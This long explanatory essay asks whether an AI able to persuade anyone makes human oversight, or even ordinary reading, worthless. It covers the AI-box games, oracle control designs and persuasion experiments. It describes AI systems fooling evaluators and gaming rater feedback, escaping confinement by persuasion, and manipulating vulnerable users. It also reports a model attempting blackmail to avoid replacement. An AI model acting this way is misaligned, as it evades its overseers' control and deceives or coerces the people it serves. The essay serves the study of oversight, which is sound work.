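# If AI can talk people into anything, can anyone safely read what it writes?

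## The objection, and what follows if it is true

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system produces before anyone trains on it, approves it or acts on it. Companies pay raters to compare a language model's answers and use the ratings to train the model further. Engineers review code that a model wrote. Safety staff read test results, some of which a model helped prepare, and decide whether the next model is fit for release. Much of the work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, assumes that people's judgments depend at least partly on how good the work is.

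A common objection is that a capable enough model could persuade its evaluators of anything, so their approval is worthless. Suppose a developer asks a model for a plan to keep its successor under control. The plan is flawed because it depends on a monitoring program that the successor could switch off. But the model's write-up answers each doubt the reviewer is likely to have with figures and reassuring experiments, and the initially sceptical reviewer approves the plan. The reviewer would also have approved a worse plan with a better write-up.

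People who work on oversight take versions of this worry seriously, but its premise is very general. A model that can talk an evaluator into anything can presumably do the same to anyone, including a person who only wanted a long document summarised. Critics conclude that the objection proves too much, since anyone who accepts it must also think it unsafe to read a summary, a program or a research paper from such a model. Whether the critics are right depends on how persuasive the model is supposed to be, and people often argue from different assumptions about that. Some imagine a very good salesman, while others imagine a machine that nobody can resist.

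### The premise and the two arguments

A reader, in what follows, is any person who takes in a model's output and may come to believe or approve something because of it. An evaluator is a reader whose verdict developers use to train, approve or reject the model's work. At full strength the premise, unbounded persuasion, is this:

> For every reader and every claim, there is a message that would make that reader accept that claim, and a capable model can find it.

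The message may differ from reader to reader and from claim to claim, so the premise does not require one sentence that persuades everybody. But it does apply to every reader, however careful or well warned, and to every claim, however false.

The objection also combines two separate assumptions, that a persuasive message exists and that the model can find it. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), a paper in computational complexity, studies persuasion by choosing which facts to disclose or how to frame them. It treats the existence of a persuasive message as a yes-or-no problem, asking whether, given a listener's probabilities, a set of facts and a claim, some selection of the facts would raise the listener's belief in the claim above a set threshold. The answer is sometimes no, for instance when none of the facts bears on the claim. When the answer is yes, the speaker still has to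 find the selection, and fifty facts allow about a quadrillion of them. A speaker who is free to lie has more options, but unbounded persuasion still requires that a persuasive message exist in every case and that the search for it never fail, which is a lot to assume.

There is some reason to believe a weaker version of the objection. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI (2023) reported that an adversary trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beat it in 97% of games by steering it into positions it misjudged. FAR.AI conjectured that people have such blind spots too, and that theirs are harder to find only because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is difficult to inspect. Even if that is right, a blind spot that makes a person wrong about something falls far short of a way to talk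 anyone into anything.

Granting the premise, the argument against oversight goes as follows.

1. For every reader and every claim, a capable model can find a message that makes the reader accept the claim.
2. An evaluator is a reader, and "this plan is good" is a claim.
3. So the model can win an evaluator's approval for any plan, good or bad.
4. If a model can win approval for bad plans as easily as for good ones, approval is no evidence that a plan is good.
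5. So oversight that rests on approval is worthless.

The parallel argument starts from the same line.

1. For every reader and every claim, a capable model can find a message that makes the reader accept the claim.
2. A person who opens a summary, a program or a paper is a reader. "This summary is accurate" is a claim, and so is "I should move my savings to this account".
3. So the model can make that person accept either claim, whatever the truth.
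4. If so, the person's conviction on finishing is no evidence of anything, and reading may leave them with any false belief or any harmful intention.
5. So nobody can safely read what such a model writes.

The first line applies to evaluators only because they are readers, so it applies to everyone else who reads. It doesn't mention oversight, training or approval. The parallel extends even beyond the people who use the model. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quotes the researcher Wei Dai imagining a system that takes any conclusion and any target audience and returns the most convincing arguments. Dai expected that once such systems existed, people could not join a discussion, online or offline, without putting their own values at risk. Such a system is close to unbounded persuasion, and Dai's conclusion covers people in general, without singling out evaluators.

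### What an approval is worth

The fourth line of the argument against oversight is a claim about evidence, which arithmetic can make exact. If 300 of 1,000 plans are good, a plan has a 30% chance of being good before review. Reviewers then accept some share of the good plans and some share of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted plan is good is the number of good plans accepted divided by the total number accepted.

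| Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Accepted and good | Accepted and bad | Chance that an accepted plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| 99% | 80% | 297 | 560 | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 297 | 693 | 30% |

Reviewers who accept 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones make mistakes, but their approval still raises the chance that a plan is good from 30% to about 66%. If they accept 99% of both, the chance stays at 30%, because the effect of approval depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. The middle row shows that persuasion can do damage without being unlimited. Those reviewers still reject one bad plan in five, but their approval raises the chance that a plan is good by only five percentage points.

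The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point from the reader's side in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, and the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and found each obviously correct in turn. He decided that in ancient history he could not tell a true argument from a false one by how convincing it was, so the right Bayesian response was to ignore the arguments and keep his prior beliefs.

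The premise is about what a model can do, but the bottom row of the table describes what happens when the model uses that ability. A model that could talk reviewers into bad plans but never tries would submit few of them, so 30% would be too high a starting figure. The developer would then be safe because of the model's character, and the reviewers would add nothing to that safety.

The other is that a reader's prior may already be good enough to rely on. If 98% of a model's summaries are accurate, a reader who accepts all of them is right 98% of the time, even though their acceptance is no evidence that any particular summary is accurate. An evaluator's job is to improve on the prior, whereas someone reading a summary mostly wants to know what is in the document. So an uninformative verdict makes oversight pointless but does not by itself make reading dangerous. The reader can trust the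 98% figure if someone checked a sample of summaries against the documents, but not if it is based on readers having found earlier summaries convincing, which is the same worthless evidence.

### What a charge of proving too much can show

An argument proves too much when its premises would also establish a conclusion that seems plainly false. *Proving Too Much* (Alexander, 2013) gives the example of a believer who tells an atheist that nobody can disprove God. Nobody can disprove Bigfoot either, so the same reasoning would support believing in Bigfoot, which the believer doesn't want to do. The medieval monk Gaunilo objected in the same way to Anselm's argument that God must exist because God is the greatest conceivable being. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

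The charge that an argument proves too much is quick to make because the critic doesn't have to find the mistake. One of Alexander's commenters pointed out that this is also its weakness, since it shows that there is a flaw but not where. Mizrahi's *On Proving Too Much* separates three things a critic may mean by the charge. The argument may be valid in form but have a false premise. It may give some support to its conclusion without settling it. Or its premises may be true but its form invalid, so that the conclusion does not follow.

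Critics can answer the objection in three ways. One may deny that AI can talk people into anything. A more cautious critic may grant that a model's persuasiveness is a reason to give approval less weight, but deny that it makes approval worthless. Another may accept that AI can talk people into anything but deny that approval is therefore no evidence, because a model that can win approval for bad plans may not actually do so. These critics agree that the objection fails as it stands, but they would give a developer quite different advice about what to do next.

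The charge has force only if the parallel conclusion is false. Nobody believes in Gaunilo's island, but plenty of thoughtful people could accept that text from a vastly more capable mind is unsafe to read. Along with Dai's remark, Kokotajlo quotes the question of whether most people might already live in a world where taking arguments at face value is a security vulnerability. Alexander thinks that refusing to be argued into strange beliefs is the correct policy for most people nearly all of the time. A defender of the objection may therefore reply that reading is unsafe too, and that the critics have found a second problem, not a refutation. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can no longer object to oversight in particular while planning to use the same model's code and research.

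In practice, most people whose argument meets this charge weaken the premise rather than give it up or accept the conclusion. When johnswentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argued that people who outsource intellectual work they could not do themselves get bad results by default, the commenter Jonathan Paulson answered that this "proves way too much". Most white-collar jobs consist of such work, he said, and it succeeds because people can often tell that a job is done right without being able to do it. The reply was that bad results are the default, not a certainty, and that outsourcing usually works where it does because the product is fairly standard and experts can catch one another's errors. (A similar charge had come up in 2022, when alignment researchers argued over whether people could judge AI-written alignment proposals.) Weakening the premise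 is reasonable, but a premise that only usually holds cannot support the conclusion that something is worthless.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) starts from a weaker premise of this kind. In its central example, a busy politician's AI adviser wants to convince her that a longtime aide is undermining her. The adviser has been right for months, including times when she was wrong and suffered for it. Her staff and the think tanks whose reports she reads rely on the same system. She comes to believe the false charge because trusting the adviser has been sensible. The post predicts that most people will be open to this sort of persuasion on matters somewhat outside current opinion, but it expressly denies that AI could convince them that 1+1=3. The forecast is worrying, but it does not describe unbounded persuasion, because people will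 still not accept some claims and the model must first build up a record of good advice.

### Why present use does not settle it

People read AI output all day, which is the obvious evidence against the parallel conclusion. Legislative staff use AI to summarise bills, engineers run code that models wrote, and most of them seem unharmed, though chatbots have talked some users into delusions.

This does count against the claim that today's models have unlimited powers of persuasion and use them. But the objection concerns a sufficiently capable model, and its defenders can say that none exists yet. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) took a similar position in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*. They thought the systems of the time were probably unable to carry out advanced manipulation of a company's staff, but they cited evidence that persuasiveness grows with model size and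 warned that abilities often emerge suddenly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give the general reason for not relying on a good record. A safeguard that works because AI systems cannot outsmart people may fail soon after they can, with little warning and little time to replace it.

The record is also less informative than it looks, even about the present, because people whom a model has misled don't know it and so don't complain. The record includes crude failures, but it would not include the politician's false belief about her aide.

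None of this is evidence for the premise. If experience with current models cannot refute a claim about future ones, it cannot establish that claim either. An objector who sets aside a billion harmless readings therefore needs some other reason to think that persuasion has no limit.

### Whether evaluators are a special case

The critics' charge also fails if there is some relevant difference between an evaluator and an ordinary reader. Two candidates deserve a proper hearing.

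Training can give a model an incentive to fool people. When people's verdicts serve as the training signal, a model that finds a way to fool them scores higher, and training reinforces whatever it did. FAR.AI makes the strong claim that exploiting the overseer is then part of the model's training objective. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since the "adversary" may just be gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. A person or tool that only evaluates the finished model gives it no such direct incentive. The same seems true of someone who just reads a summary it wrote, so a model might be very good at fooling evaluators without being dangerous to ordinary readers.

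This argument has a lot of merit, but the distinction that matters is whether an output was optimised for approval, meaning that training or selection favoured it because readers accepted it, and not whether its reader is an evaluator. Evaluators are people, and a confident tone or tidy layout that wins them over will probably work on other people too, wherever the model is later used. Ordinary readers also influence training through the ratings they leave. Dassanayake and colleagues describe experiments by Williams and colleagues in which models optimised for user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings while behaving properly with others. Even evaluators whose judgments are kept out of training can affect it indirectly. If developers abandon a training run or change its settings because of what evaluators found, they introduce some pressure to satisfy the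 evaluators, much as researchers who consult a test set too often end up fitting their systems to it. An objector who relies on this distinction has changed premises, since the objection now depends on selection among outputs and no longer on a model's ability to convince anyone of anything.

The other candidate is stakes. On this view, oversight has to work even in the worst case, while reading only has to be worthwhile on average. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Choosing restaurants from a chatbot's suggestions is low-stakes in this sense, but deciding whether to deploy a model that might be dangerous is not.

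Suppose that accepting a good output gains one point and accepting a bad one loses one point. At the table's figure of 66%, a reader gains about a third of a point per acceptance on average. If a wrong acceptance instead loses 100 points, as it might for a release decision, an evaluator with the same 66% loses more than 33 points per acceptance. It is therefore consistent to believe that the same level of human judgment is good enough for reading and hopeless for oversight.

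But the 66% figure applies only to readers who can still partly tell good from bad, and unbounded persuasion takes that ability away. If the answers they accept are good only 30% of the time, the same as the prior, the low-stakes reader also loses, by an average of 0.4 points per acceptance. Averaging helps only if someone eventually learns which acceptances were mistakes, and a reader whom a model can convince of anything may never find out. The appeal to stakes therefore works on a moderate view of AI persuasion, but not on the premise as stated. Stakes also don't divide neatly between evaluators and ordinary readers. A rater who scores one answer among many thousands is an evaluator with little at stake, while an engineer who has access to a model's weights and chats with it after hours is an ordinary reader with a lot at stake.

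### Safe to read and safe to rely on

Part of the appeal of both the objection and the reply that it proves too much comes from confusing two kinds of safety. An output can have either kind without the other. It is safe to read if reading it does not damage the reader's judgment or lead them into harmful action, and safe to rely on if it is correct enough to act on.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes AI outputs that are harmless to read but unsafe to rely on. It considers developers who use AI agents to research whether the next generation of agents is safe, and it assumes that the agents are not scheming. The resulting safety assessment may still be convincing and badly wrong, because training on human feedback removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The paper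 concludes that approval does not indicate correctness on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. The problem may not even be in any single piece of work. Ten papers might each give honest evidence that the next agent is safe but all rest on one unnoticed assumption, so a reviewer who counts them as ten independent findings becomes far too confident that the agent is safe to release.

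In the reverse case, every sentence of a message may be accurate, so checking its facts would not protect the reader. For example, an AI system working inside a company might find compromising facts about an employee and write to say that it will disclose them unless the employee widens its access. Dassanayake and colleagues class this as coercion, which works by changing what it is rational for the victim to do and needs no false statement. They note that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement.

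Unbounded persuasion threatens both kinds of safety, which is why the parallel argument works so easily. Weaker premises may threaten only one. The worry in Bowkis and colleagues' paper, for example, counts directly against relying on approval but gives no reason to stop reading. So a version of the objection may well avoid the charge of proving too much, provided that its defenders say which kind of safety they mean and stop claiming that AI can persuade every reader of every claim.

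How much survives depends on the use of AI, and the answers to four questions about that use mostly determine how much.

1. Did training or selection optimise the output for approval? If so, its errors will tend to be ones that readers miss, even if the model has no wish to persuade anybody. If not, an error is more likely to be of an ordinary kind that a careful reader has some chance of noticing.

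2. How much can the model say? The premise allows a message of any length and content. A bare yes or no leaves a model little to work with, and months of conversation, with a memory of what moved the reader last time, leave it a lot. The AI-box games, in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, lie somewhere between.

3. Is there an independent check, a way of settling whether to accept the output whose result the output's wording cannot change? A measurement is one, and so is a program that verifies a mathematical proof line by line. In the interactive proofs of computer science, the checker accepts a false claim with at most a small, known probability, however clever the party arguing for it. A second person who reads the same text and finds it convincing is not an independent check.

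4. What does one wrong acceptance cost? Where the answer is a poor dinner, a reader can afford to be wrong often and learn from it. Where it is the release of a dangerous system, a reviewer who is right 66% of the time is nowhere near good enough, and neither is one who is right 99% of the time if the loss is large enough and nobody can undo it.

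## An AI that may only send text

It is easiest to believe that an AI could talk someone into anything when it talks to one person through a single text channel. People were arguing about such systems long before chatbots became common, because restricting a dangerous AI to text seemed like an easy way to make it safe. The developers would keep it on sealed hardware and exchange only typed messages with it until they were sure it was safe. The usual reply was that an AI much smarter than a person would persuade someone to let it out.

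### The AI-box games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran a test with people who said that nothing typed on a screen could change their minds. He played an AI confined to a box, and the other player, the gatekeeper, decided whether to let it out. They talked for at least two hours in a private chat channel, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 if the AI was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell took the bet in March and David McFadzean took it for $20 in July, and both let the AI out.

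The players had agreed beforehand only on the minimum time and on secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards and reports that he had followed the AI's rules in both games. The person playing the AI may lie or threaten within the story but may not offer or threaten anything outside it. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Typing the words by mistake does not count, and neither does accepting a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. Gatekeepers may resist in any way they like, including by dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced, as long as they keep talking.

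Several of the rules deprive gatekeepers of defences they would have in a real laboratory. The AI player supplies the result of any test, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one that works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. Gatekeepers may not consult friends or a committee. The rule about blueprints helps them, though, because a real AI might well escape through a gift its keeper thought harmless.

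Yudkowsky later played three more games after people offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. The gatekeeper who lost the first of these three wrote that he had intended not to care about the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

Nobody outside the games knows what Yudkowsky typed. His rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the result, so that nobody can read the winning argument and decide that it would not have worked on them. He has said only that he used no special trick and did it the hard way. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell how much he relied on the particular person or on the artificial setting. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

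Other people's results are mixed. *AI boxing*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects and set no time limit. Like Yudkowsky, he got out in many of his trials but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage credits emotional trickery and advises players to work out what would move their particular opponent. Tuxedage lost a first game in January 2013 and two paid games in September, and by the end of the year counted three wins and three losses. One of the September games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Tuxedage charged $300 to play and would have received $750 for a win.

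*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a gatekeeper who gave in. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* and *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* are accounts by AI players who failed to persuade their gatekeepers. The gatekeeper in the first of these two games found it uninteresting. A commenter explained that a gatekeeper who answers every offer with "that may be so, but I won't let you out" risks little more than two hours of boredom.

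### How far the games support the premise

The games refute the gatekeepers' claim that no words could make them open the box, since some of them opened it after a couple of hours with another human. A much more capable persuader would presumably succeed more often. Yudkowsky's losses do little to refute unbounded persuasion, because the premise is about a very capable model rather than a human.

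But the premise covers every reader, and these gatekeepers were not a random sample. At first, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing. Gatekeepers who had a lot of money at stake, or who were determined to win, often held out. It is hard to know what that implies for a real box, because a real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than a few thousand dollars, but a real AI could also make offers of real value.

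The premise is also that an AI could persuade people of any claim, whereas these gatekeepers only had to type a short phrase. They could do that without believing that the AI was safe, or even that there was an AI. The gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out in the third game still supported boxing as a precaution afterward, so whatever led him to open the box did not convince him of Yudkowsky's view of boxing.

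The AI players also had hours to learn what worked, with a reply to each attempt. A persuader can learn much less from someone who reads a page once and closes it. One commenter said he would often respond to a real boxed AI by thinking about it overnight and asking some other smart people, which anyone reading a summary can also do.

Yudkowsky has described a harder version of the game, in which the gatekeeper has promised to destroy the AI immediately and the AI player gets one sentence to prevent it. He thought he would have a decent chance of winning. Someone replied that there must be a length below which intelligence stops helping, because even the best possible one-character message won't convince anyone of much. Nobody knows what that length is. If it exists, a developer who accepts that long conversations with an AI are dangerous could still get some use out of the AI by keeping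 its messages shorter than that.

### Answers from a short list

Researchers use the term "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow system. The main difficulty is that people read the answers and act on them, which they would still do if the oracle were perfectly isolated.

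In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) ask what people could safely get from an oracle in the worst case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. Unless something prevents it, the oracle will give that answer. This amounts to assuming unlimited power to persuade, applied to the single decision of whether to release it.

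In the simpler of their two designs, people draw up a list of acceptable answers and the oracle can only pick one. Suppose a city has eight old water pumps and wants to know which will fail first. Before asking, the engineers write down eight answers, "Pump 1" to "Pump 8". The oracle returns a number from one to eight, which carries three bits of information because three yes-or-no choices can single out one of eight possibilities. The engineers then read the matching answer, which they wrote themselves, so the oracle cannot add a reason or a compliment to persuade them.

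The oracle's answer is safe to read but may be unsafe to rely on, because it can still name the wrong pump. If pump 7 is about to fail, the oracle may answer "Pump 3", and the engineers will spend the week inspecting a working pump. An oracle that knew the truth and wanted a failure would be worse than picking a pump at random, which would name pump 7 one time in eight. Inspecting pump 3 would show the engineers that the advice was wrong, but not which pump was about to fail.

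The vetting therefore has to cover what people will do after each answer as well as how the answer reads. If "Pump 3" would lead the city to cut off a hospital's water, it does not belong on the list, however harmless it sounds. Once the engineers have checked that they can accept the city's response to each of the eight answers, the oracle can do no more damage in one round than the worst of those responses would.

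An answer can also change the outcome it describes. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, an oracle names the share that will do best over the coming week. With eight shares on the list, its reward would be (8 − rank)/7, where rank is the named share's place at the end of the week, so the best share earns it 1 and the worst earns it 0. But investors who hear the answer may rush to buy, so the oracle does best by naming whichever share its announcement would push to the top. The design suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

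Short answers that are safe separately can also combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but who need ten bits to choose among 1,024 possibilities. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half is harmless by itself, but together they form one of 1,024 messages that nobody has vetted. If neither oracle receives its reward until both have answered, both gain by spelling out a dangerous message. The remedy is to check the first half and settle that oracle's reward before asking for the second half. The same problem arises with one oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions. Ten rounds of the pump question allow more than a billion different sequences of answers.

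Some questions, such as which of several research projects deserves funding, have no answer that anyone can look up later. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They accept that people may judge this subjectively. The reward then depends on human approval again, as in the training that rewards models for fooling their raters, but the oracle can't write anything in its own favour. It could still choose the project whose leaders write the most impressive reports.

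### Answers written as if nobody will read them

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for persuading anyone and doesn't limit the length of an answer. It handles a question in these steps.

1. People ask about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer.
3. A random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer.
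4. In a small share of cases nobody will, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for coming close to it.
5. In all other cases the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, S measures the answer's accuracy, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when its answer is erased, so it gains nothing from a message that would persuade readers to open the box. Even if only one answer in 100 is erased, all of the oracle's expected reward comes from those erasures, so it does best to answer as if nobody will read what it writes.

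The score has to be one that forecasters maximise by giving their honest expectation, such as minus the squared error. If a company is equally likely to make 10 or 30, the average squared error is 100 for an answer of 20 and 200 for an answer of 10.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. Each company makes a fixed profit if nobody reads the oracle's forecast. If people read it, the company makes 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. A small neural network trained only on erasures learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read the forecast, but its predictions stayed wrong when people did.

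That error is a drawback of the design, but the design also avoids rewarding the oracle for forecasts that help make themselves true. If an oracle were instead rewarded for being right after publication, the same formula would lead it to forecast 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Its record would be perfect, but publishing the forecast would have caused part of the profit.

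*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good answer to a question about future risks leads people to prevent what it predicts. For example, an oracle might forecast that pump 7 will fail within nine days if nobody hears the forecast. Engineers who hear it can then replace the pump before it fails. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people never have to discard a real answer.

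The design only works for a limited range of questions. To learn from it whether a medical treatment works, people must try the treatment after an erasure, when they have no answer to encourage them. They cannot ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is erased, because the first oracle might anticipate this and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's reply. The automatic scorer must also be impossible to manipulate.

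A more serious weakness is that the design works only if the oracle cares about its reward and nothing else. If it had picked up another aim in training, it could write to influence its readers and lose only the occasional reward after an erasure. The short list is safer here because the oracle can't send a dangerous message that isn't on the list, whatever its aims.

Armstrong and O'Rourke grant that some message would make the reader open the box and that the oracle can find it, yet people still get useful answers. The argument that nobody can safely read what a persuasive AI writes must also assume that the AI is free to send the harmful message and has some reason to.

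### Whether to stop reading now

Ordinary chatbots choose their own words, and some people think that is reason enough to avoid them. In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong asked readers to minimize their direct use of chatbots, because their sanity might be at stake. The post mentioned reports of users becoming delusional and predicted superhuman persuasion within the decade, but its main point was that the longer people argue with someone, the more that person can influence them. The writer's grandparents, who were bright and had publicly committed to not buying a timeshare, bought one after a few hours alone with a salesman. The writer thought AI safety researchers were especially at risk, because a misaligned system would benefit from destabilizing the people most likely to shut it down.

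Commenters were mostly unpersuaded. One found the case reasonable but could hardly imagine giving up such useful tools. Another thought the danger required an AI that could target researchers through chat but could not do harm in the many other ways open to it, and that this situation would not last long. The writer answered that the threat came from half-competent rogue systems that had begun to recognise the same user across sessions. But another commenter noted that some chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

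Others doubted that the chatbots were trying to influence anyone. A system that matches the user's mood and plays whatever role seems called for can lead a vulnerable person into delusion without aiming to. This is a good objection to claims about the chatbots' intentions, but it doesn't make it any safer for a vulnerable person to keep chatting.

Dassanayake and colleagues reserve their warning for much more advanced systems. In the extreme case they describe, a model can reliably convince most people of any viewpoint within a single conversation, and they hold that any interaction with it would be "dangerous by default". This is weaker than unbounded persuasion, since it covers most people rather than everyone and allows the model a whole conversation. The the words "by default" also leave room for precautions, and limiting the model to a three-bit answer is about as strong a precaution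 as anyone can take without switching it off.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers also greatly limits how much information it can give. If English text carries roughly one bit per character, a common estimate, a page of 3,000 characters holds as much information as 1,000 choices among eight answers. Even that understates the loss, because somebody has to write the eight answers, so the oracle can only choose among ideas that people have already had. It can pick which of eight known drugs to test first, but it can't suggest a ninth. If a programmer whose software keeps crashing could list eight causes and be sure that the right one was among them, she would already have done most of the work of finding it. A counterfactual oracle can come up with a figure that nobody had thought of, but only where a machine will later measure the truth, which rules out most of what people now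 ask AI to write.

Giving up AI summaries makes little sense for everyday reading, because the reader loses something useful every day to avoid a power of persuasion well beyond anything in the box games. Milder precautions sacrifice less. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested limiting how long people interact with a very persuasive AI, having a weaker model rewrite its output, using text instead of audio or video, and preferring tools that produce code or formal proofs over ones that produce prose.

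The bargain looks better when a single mistake could be disastrous, as with a plan for controlling a model's successor. Staff who were afraid to read the model's write-up could draft eight plans themselves and let the model only choose one. It might choose the worst, so all eight would have to be good enough to use, and the staff would have done nearly all the work.

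## How far conversation with AI has moved people

The AI-box games involved a few dozen people and had no control group, and the transcripts of the best-known games are secret. Since late 2024, researchers have measured AI persuasion on more than 80,000 people, with control groups and published data. They instructed the models to persuade, so the results show roughly how persuasive AI can be when that is its goal.

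### AI against debaters and canvassers

The most demanding comparison with humans comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for up to ten turns, and then rated it again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. A persuader's effect is the difference between the final ratings of the people it chatted with and those of the control group, adjusted for each person's initial rating.

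The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. They included ordinary crowd workers and the top finishers in a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy proposals, picking ones they expected to argue well, and had about eight paid hours to research them. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

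| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points on average. In the first two experiments, the most persuasive human moved people by an estimated 9.9 points. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. That is a striking result for a 15-minute conversation, although a person can go from mild opposition to mild support with only a small change in opinion.

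In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control chat, a chat with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and a chat with AI raised it by 21.3 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when the sacrifice is small.

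Most of this persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision about donating. A political campaign needs a change of mind to last until the vote, but an evaluator who approves a bad plan soon after being persuaded may do all the damage before the effect fades.

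### Where the lead comes from

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed in some conversations, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

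Coaching the human debaters achieved much less. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily have been chance.

AI mostly used the extra words to make more factual claims, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. A correlation between 13 averages can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, and the restriction changed length and speed at the same time. But participants' ratings fit the idea that claims mattered, because they rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and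 on how much they had learned, and only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that works on a particular listener, or a long list may simply look like a strong case.

If the AI's lead comes from writing more, a developer can remove much of it by limiting how much a model may write to its reviewers. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and a reviewer can't judge a complicated safety plan from 55-word messages.

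### More facts, and more false ones

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already suggested that information is what makes chatbots persuasive. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. It tried eight instructions for the models, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

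Telling the models to use information also made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, was told to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate.

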